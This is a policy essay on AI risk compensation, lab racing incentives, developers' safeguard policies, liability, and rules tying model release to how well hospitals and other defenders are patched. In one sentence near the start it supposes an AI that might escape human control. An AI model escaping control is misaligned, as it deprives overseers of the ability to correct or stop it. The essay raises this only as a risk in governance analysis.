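Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and several co-authors have studied a similar problem inside the AI industry. In their models, a developer has to trade off its system's capability against its safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains one of these models, by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and share it with every company. A company could build the system it had planned, at lower risk, or it could build a more capable system that is as risky as the original plan, to improve its chance of beating its rivals. If every company builds the more capable system, competition can use up the whole gain in safety.

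In some versions of the model, total risk even rises. Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice, because it would require a safety method that works at every level of capability and a race with a particular mathematical form. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors aren't yet using them.

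The result doesn't require competition. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single AI lab that does no safety work of its own. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses a level of capability C. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the lab maximises

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. If S is greater than k, the lab does best to choose C = S − k. The table uses a k of 10, and the last two columns add a limit of 30 on the capability that the lab can achieve or would want.

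| Safety work by outsiders | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 30 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 80 | 70 | 42% | 30 | 69% |
| 160 | 150 | 39% | 30 | 83% |

Without a limit on capability, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because it persuades the lab to build something it otherwise wouldn't. With a limit, more safety work makes survival less likely at first and then more likely. The post compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led more people to fly, and later ones made flying very safe because passengers gain little from a more reckless flight.

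Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about competing companies. If they already build the most capable systems they can, they have no room to take more risk, so any safety gain lowers the danger. Small safety gains are most likely to backfire when companies are holding back out of caution.

These results depend on several assumptions. Taking more risk has to bring a better product or a better chance of winning. The safety gain has to carry over to more capable systems, and the developer has to know about it before choosing what to build. The models also assume that no regulator stops the developer from taking more risk in response to the gain. The post leaves open whether the effect is large or small for AI. It suggests that training models on human feedback, which made them more reliable, may have made labs comfortable releasing more capable ones, but it gives no evidence that this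 happened.

The mathematical models deal mostly with making AI systems safer, whereas adaptation protects the rest of society. Some defences fit the models well, because they make a disaster less likely at a given level of capability. But a filter that stops phishing emails doesn't make it safer to build an AI that might escape human control. A developer could sensibly respond to the filter by having its AI refuse fewer requests to write emails, but would have no good reason to relax its other precautions.

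### The prize for winning

If competition drives most of the risk-taking, outside defences may have little effect on it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two motives. He models three labs in the period when AI begins to automate its own development. A catastrophe would wipe out all three, so each has a reason to be careful. But each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and wants the commercial prize for finishing first.

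Gan assumes, based on an AI Futures Project scenario, that racing at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, the same period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. By his average calculation, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, and the harm to other labs that each lab ignores accounts for 35%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the shares are 44% and 56%. These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate real risks. They also leave out the public's losses, so each lab ignores more harm than the model implies.

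Other work also points to competition. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023). In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, summarised by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simple race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and responded to their opponent's last move. A game can't show how a company's board would behave, but the result fits the models.

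This work supports the claim that rivalry makes developers take risks. But none of it varies how well society can defend itself, so it doesn't show how much more risk developers would take if defences were better.

### What companies give as their reasons

If better defences made developers careless, company policies might cite those defences as grounds for weaker safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies mostly cite rivals instead.

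OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened. It would also have to judge that adjusting its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release would raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

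Society's defences don't appear in that clause. They could still matter indirectly, because a company could more easily argue that weaker safeguards add little risk in a well-defended country. This is an inference, and OpenAI doesn't make that argument.

Outside defences do affect which dangers the framework covers. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its severe harms would be immediate, or inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate". So if society found a good remedy for a slow-moving harm, OpenAI could stop tracking the capability that causes it. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. It says persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm, and adds that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". This is the closest either company comes to handing a risk over to society. But OpenAI doesn't claim that society is ready for it, and says it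 will deal with persuasion through other policies, including a ban on using its products for political manipulation.

The framework also contains an example of the opposite. If a model could help an expert create a new biological threat, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and would also contribute to pandemic preparedness. It treats this danger so seriously partly because few societal safeguards exist.

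Anthropic made a larger change when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the 2025 policy, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. The July 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

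Anthropic's stated reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The new policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve that decision. Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant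 competitors have strong safety measures that it can't yet match.

One entry in Anthropic's policy combines a weaker commitment with help for outside defences. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even well-resourced groups would gain little. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard itself, but it does promise to extend its existing protections to more uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early. It doesn't say that governments' readiness makes up for its weaker commitment, though a critic could read the policy as passing part of the job to them.

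Z.AI and Concordia AI openly tie their threshold for release to society's resilience. This could be sensible or careless, depending on who measures that resilience.

Governments also combine the two approaches. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" and encouraged open-weight models. It also called for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats, and for screening of synthetic DNA orders. The plan's main reasons for lighter rules were faster innovation and competition with other countries, not the new defences. In military AI, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) also points to rivalry, arguing that companies and safety organisations use talk of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards.

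These documents show that developers will tie their safeguards to what rivals do, and that governments may fund defences while promising lighter rules. Better defences could plausibly weaken safeguards too, but nobody has shown that they do. A company might never write down that it relaxed its safeguards because defences had improved, so changes in behaviour would be better evidence. Researchers could check, for example, whether developers block fewer hacking requests after software companies get faster at installing security patches, and whether they do so only for the kinds of attack that the patches prevent.

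### Restriction can breed complacency too

A limit on AI may also reassure people who ought to be preparing. Flood researchers call a similar problem the *levee effect*. A levee keeps a river out of a town in most years, so people build more houses behind it. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys much more than it would have before the levee was built.

Suppose a town floods once every ten years and loses 10 each time, an average of 1 a year. A levee stops all but the worst floods, which come once a century. The average loss falls to 0.1 a year if the town stays the same, but returns to 1 if ten times as much property stands behind the levee. The town then loses 100 in a single flood, which is harder to recover from than losing 10 every ten years.

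Levees are a form of adaptation to climate change, but they protect people in much the same way that limits on AI models capable of hacking protect hospitals. Both keep the danger away until they fail, and people have less reason to prepare while they hold.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect across the United States in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023). They found that building levees was associated with urban growth accelerating by 62% in the protected areas, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. Some of the difference may arise because governments build levees where they expect towns to grow. The effect has weakened since the 1970s, so it isn't inevitable, but rules can encourage it. Federal law requires many homeowners in flood zones to buy flood insurance as a condition of their mortgage, but exempts most of those behind an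 officially approved levee.

Complacency about flood defences may endanger lives as well as property. Along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found denser populations in the better-protected areas, and higher death rates there during a flood in 2017. This is weak evidence about complacency, since it covers only one flood and the areas may differ in other ways.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the same image for AI. They warn that if nonproliferation is the main defence, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". They also explain why a government might neglect resilience. Restricting AI companies feels morally satisfying because those companies create the risk, and a president can impose restrictions alone. Resilience needs legislation, money and co-operation between many agencies, which they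 think the American government is bad at. This account of political incentives is plausible, but a government that is bad at organising defences would neglect them even without a limit on AI, so the limit may not be the cause.

The levee effect is therefore better documented than complacency about AI, in either direction. Houses behind levees are also easier to count than precautions that a hospital didn't take. The clearest lesson for AI is that a barrier is more dangerous if people think it is permanent. A hospital that expects limits on AI models capable of hacking to last six months has a reason to start strengthening its security now.

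Experiments on climate policy directly test whether hearing about a technical fallback makes people less willing to prevent a problem. The fallback is usually solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found that Germans who were told about geoengineering spent more on offsetting carbon emissions than those who weren't. Cherry and colleagues (2021) found no sign that such information reduced Americans' support for a carbon tax. But Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that people who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air supported cutting emissions somewhat less, because climate change then seemed less threatening. In a game devised by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), "citizens" kept contributing to prevention after a "policymaker" had used geoengineering. The policymakers expected them to stop and often rejected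 geoengineering for that reason, which left everyone worse off, so fear of complacency can do harm even when people don't become complacent. However, the participants in these experiments were members of the public with little money at stake, and a company that profits from an early release may respond differently.

### Making developers pay

Liability would deal with moral hazard directly. In the example at the start of this section, the developer released early because it bore only 2 of the 10 in extra harm. If the law made it pay the full 10, it would wait, because an early release earns only 5. If better defences then cut the extra harm to 3, it would release early, and society would gain. With full liability, a developer can respond to better defences by taking more risk without making anyone else worse off.

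Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $100 billion causes a loss of $1 trillion, it pays at most a tenth, so it would be far too careless even without better defences. Defences that halved the loss wouldn't change what the firm paid, so they wouldn't make it more careless. Liability also can't help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

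Compulsory insurance can raise the amount available for victims, and it can encourage developers to take care if insurers charge less to those with better safeguards. Insurers would find it hard to set such prices for rare disasters, because they have no past losses to base them on. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The law caps what they owe, so the public still bears part of the risk of a very large accident.

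Courts would also have to connect the harm to a particular model. That is hardest with open-weight models, because the developer usually has no records and the attacker may have combined the model with others. If courts demand strong proof, liability will fall mainly on developers of closed models, even though they can do more to prevent misuse.

Making developers pay for all the harm could create moral hazard among victims. A hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to install updates. To counter this, courts can reduce compensation for victims who neglected basic precautions.

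Liability also doesn't reduce what a developer stands to gain by winning the race. In Gan's model, even making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs keep racing. He expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow development. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals would only partly follow. Liability could make developers more careful about the harm their models do to others, but a developer that expects to lose everything by coming second may still take the risk.

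## Can limits on release be tied to how well defended society is?

Liability makes a developer pay after its model has done harm. A government could also act beforehand by holding a model back until particular defences exist, then letting the developer release it in stages. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this idea, but they include little about how to tell whether society is ready.

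### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Developers could still release most models freely. If a frontier model passed a danger threshold but was useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank vets people who want its medical data. Others could run the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. The sandbox is safer because one careless or dishonest researcher could leak a downloaded copy. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open access.

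In a shorter essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel say that stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and shared thresholds for open release have to support each other. Evaluators would ask whether a model is safe to release "under current conditions", so better defences could in principle move it into a less restricted tier. But the longer report says preparation must "reinforce, not replace" AI governance. It gives no figure for the danger threshold or for the preparation, and leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

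Petropoulos and colleagues use OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to show why developers need a shared standard. Before releasing it in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to do malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI's test was sensible, but it compared gpt-oss only with other models and didn't measure whether hospitals or power companies could cope with any of them.

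### Testing before release in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was expert in virology but poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the scheme. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

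The 30 days pass before the trusted partners receive the model, so the partners can't use that time for repairs. The order doesn't set a minimum head start for the partners or require them to finish any repairs before the public gets the model.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their August deadline for the detailed framework, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that it applies only to closed models, although the order makes no such distinction. If CEPA is right, the framework does not cover open models, whose release cannot be reversed.

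Congress has considered stronger rules. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, campaign organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking them to require independent testing both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model (ARI, 2026). Such a rule might have covered the unreleased OpenAI prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face in July. The campaigners also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

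Such tests measure the model, not society's defences. The software industry group BSA (2026) comes closer to a readiness condition by calling for trusted defenders to get early access to a model, so that they can find and patch critical flaws before its release. To make this a rule, a government would have to decide how many flaws must be patched before release and who counts them.

### A fixed period or a readiness target?

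The simplest rule is to give defenders a fixed head start. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, a developer weighs the benefit to defenders against the losses from each week's delay. The best head start for Claude Mythos Preview is 24 weeks in this model. It is shorter if delay causes greater losses, and longer if the new model is a bigger advance on the last one. But the 24-week figure is for defenders with two flaws to deal with. With one flaw it would be 12 weeks, and real defenders have thousands, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a government should wait.

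A fixed period gives everyone a date to plan for, but it may be longer than a browser maker needs and much too short for a hospital. A readiness target can account for these differences if somebody can measure readiness. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a related difficulty in defining a dangerous level of hacking skill, because new flaws keep appearing while people patch the old ones.

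Four employees of the telecoms company Comcast wrote a proposal for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, on how early access might work. They want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, how access widens, who coordinates it and who enforces the terms. Organisations would qualify if an attack on them could do enough damage, or if their technology makes them likely to find important flaws. Comcast would probably qualify, so its employees have a stake in the rules, but they are right that no private company can see all the software that essential services rely on. They want the timing of access to match defenders' readiness, but they don't say how to measure it.

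### An illustration

The rule below, including all its numbers, is invented to show what a complete design would have to specify. It applies to a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

- *First access.* Companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software get the model on the first day. So do security firms that protect many small organisations, because a clinic without security staff couldn't use the model itself.
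- *Readiness.* Independent testers list the critical flaws that the model finds in its first two months. They then multiply the share of those flaws that have a patch by the share of machines on which people have installed the patches. When this figure reaches 60% in every essential sector, the developer may offer the model to the public through an interface, with safeguards. At 80%, it may publish the weights.
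- *Deadline.* Any remaining limits lapse after 12 months, unless the regulator publishes its reasons for a single extension of six months.
- *Rival release.* If tests show that anyone can already download an equally skilled model, the limits end, and every verified defender gets access the same day.

Suppose there are only two sectors, and large companies own 90% of the machines while hospitals own the rest.

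| Month | Flaws with a patch | Patches installed, companies | Patches installed, hospitals | Readiness, companies | Readiness, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| 6 | 80% | 95% | 50% | 76% | 40% |
| 9 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 90% | 67% |
| 12 | 98% | 95% | 80% | 93% | 78% |

The public gets the hosted model by month nine. At the deadline, hospitals are two points short of the standard for releasing the weights, so the regulator has to extend the limit or let it lapse.

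A rival could easily make that decision irrelevant, because in July the best open models were only four to seven months behind at hacking. If an equally skilled open model came out in month five, the limits would end while hospitals were still below 40%. The limits would stay in place if the rival model were weaker, so the rule needs a test of the model's skill and not just news of its release.

Faster installation would help more than a later deadline. If visiting engineers helped hospitals install 80% of the patches by month six instead of 50%, hospital readiness would be 64%. The public could then have the hosted model up to three months earlier, and hospitals would be much safer if a rival appeared.

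### Who certifies readiness, and who might cheat?

A developer that wants to sell its model has a reason to declare society ready. An official may prefer to wait, since people will blame that official for an attack. The NSA has a different conflict of interest, because it gathers intelligence by hacking foreign computers and some unpatched flaws help it do so. CEPA also doubts that the American government has all the expertise to run the evaluations alone, and points out that allies can't see the criteria. It would be safer for outside auditors to measure readiness and publish the results, and for an agency to decide only on release.

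The readiness figure is easy to manipulate. A software maker could shorten the list by calling its flaws minor. Even honest people disagree about severity, as the ratings of the Glasswing flaws showed. The list also has to stay fixed. If companies have patched 360 of 400 flaws, they have reached 90%, but if the model then finds another 200, they fall to 60% even though nobody has become less careful. A figure based on a fixed list is stable but gradually goes out of date.

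Auditors could guard against both problems by using the model to attack realistic copies of hospital networks and counting how many attacks fail. Hospitals and software makers wouldn't know in advance which flaws the auditors would try. This would cost more than counting patches, but the copies have other uses. One American research programme, for example, is already building hospital-scale simulations to test defensive tools.

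Some companies might also delay on purpose. Google and Microsoft, for example, make critical software and also sell access to closed AI models. Such a company would have a reason to patch slowly if its unrepaired flaws kept a free competitor off the market. The deadline limits how much it can gain by delaying. Landolt and colleagues cite earlier economic work on disclosing software flaws, in which the best deadline is long enough for a company to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. The software industry settled on 90 days.

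### Hospitals, schools and poorer countries

In the illustration, average readiness across all machines is 88% in month nine. A rule based on that average would have let the developer publish the weights then, when a third of the listed flaws were still unfixed on a typical hospital machine. Requiring every sector to pass protects hospitals and schools, but it lets the slowest sector delay the release for everyone else.

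*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls such places "trailing-edge organizations". They run old systems, can't pay what banks pay for security staff, and have been safe partly because there were too few skilled attackers to bother with them. Cheap AI attacks would remove that protection. Yet Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. The paper argues that a head start is wasted unless somebody decides which defenders most need help, turns the model into tools that suit them, and sends people to install those tools. It compares a delay without this work to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been vaccinated and the vaccines were less potent than Western ones.

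OpenAI gives access to a wider group. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, the company planned in April to extend its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also wants to reach others through security providers and industry bodies. Going through providers is probably the quickest way to reach small clinics, because one provider may look after hundreds of them.

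Poorer countries present a harder problem. Published weights can be downloaded anywhere, so a rule that considered only American hospitals' defences would let an American regulator approve a release that exposed hospitals in Kenya. A rule that waited for every country to be ready might never allow a release, and Kenyans who can't afford closed models would lose a free one. No choice of threshold avoids this conflict. Rich countries could reduce it by paying for defences abroad. Ee and Kraprayoon want allies to receive engineers and working tools as well as access, but many of the least protected countries are not close American allies.

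### If the judgement is wrong

The example rule puts hosted access before open weights because a company can withdraw a hosted model if break-ins rise. But safeguards block many attacks while the model is hosted, so a few months with few break-ins are weak evidence of what will happen once the weights are open and users can remove those safeguards.

The regulator could require a margin of safety. If the auditors' figure might be ten points too high, the regulator could require an audited 90% to be confident that the true figure is at least 80%. In the illustration, hospitals wouldn't reach 90% within the year, and by then a rival would probably have released something similar.

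Society has a better chance of recovering from a mistaken release if the danger is hacking than if it is a biological attack. Hospitals can keep installing patches after the weights are public, and each patch makes the model less useful against them. Biological defences take longer to build, and the first serious attack could kill many people. A readiness rule for biology would therefore need masks, clean air and working DNA screening in place before release, with a deadline years away or no deadline at all.

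### Why defences are under-supplied

A readiness rule is useful only if somebody builds the defences, and the people who would have to pay for them often get little of the benefit. Suppose a water company could spend 10 on security that would save it 6 in expected losses and save its customers 20. Society would gain 16 overall, but the company would lose 4, so it may well do nothing. The problem is more extreme for volunteers who maintain open-source code, because they protect millions of strangers for free. Ee and Kraprayoon add that security firms have little reason to design products for small utilities and hospitals, because that market is fragmented and has little money.

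Governments can correct this, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that many separate bodies have to act. The work includes passing laws, providing money, building early-warning systems, and getting information quickly to the people who run schools and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan blame America's slow progress on decades of added procedure and the many points at which someone can block a decision. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

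Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries told company boards to act in months, not years. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that every business using software strengthen its defences within the next few months, and that the government help decide which flaws to patch first.

The June executive order made a start on that. It told officials to set up a clearinghouse to check flaws and coordinate patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. But an executive order can't create new funding, so this one asked the budget office to look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI to detect flaws, the step AI has already sped up the most.

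The sums funders have named are small or hard to compare. ARPA-H, the American government's health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. That is about $7,000 for each of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals, and it pays for developing the tools, not for staff to run them. Anthropic's credits for Glasswing and open-source security come to as much as $135 million, but hospitals can't use credits to pay engineers. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to health research and AI resilience together, without saying how it would divide the money.

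Tying release to readiness could bring in more money for defences. If public access to the model in the illustration were worth $50 million a month to its developer, getting hospitals ready three months sooner would be worth up to $150 million, more than three times the ARPA-H programme. The developer would then have a financial reason to improve defences rather than leave them to others. But other developers whose models were waiting for the same hospitals would benefit too, so each might wait for another to pay. A regulator could prevent that by charging all of them a share.
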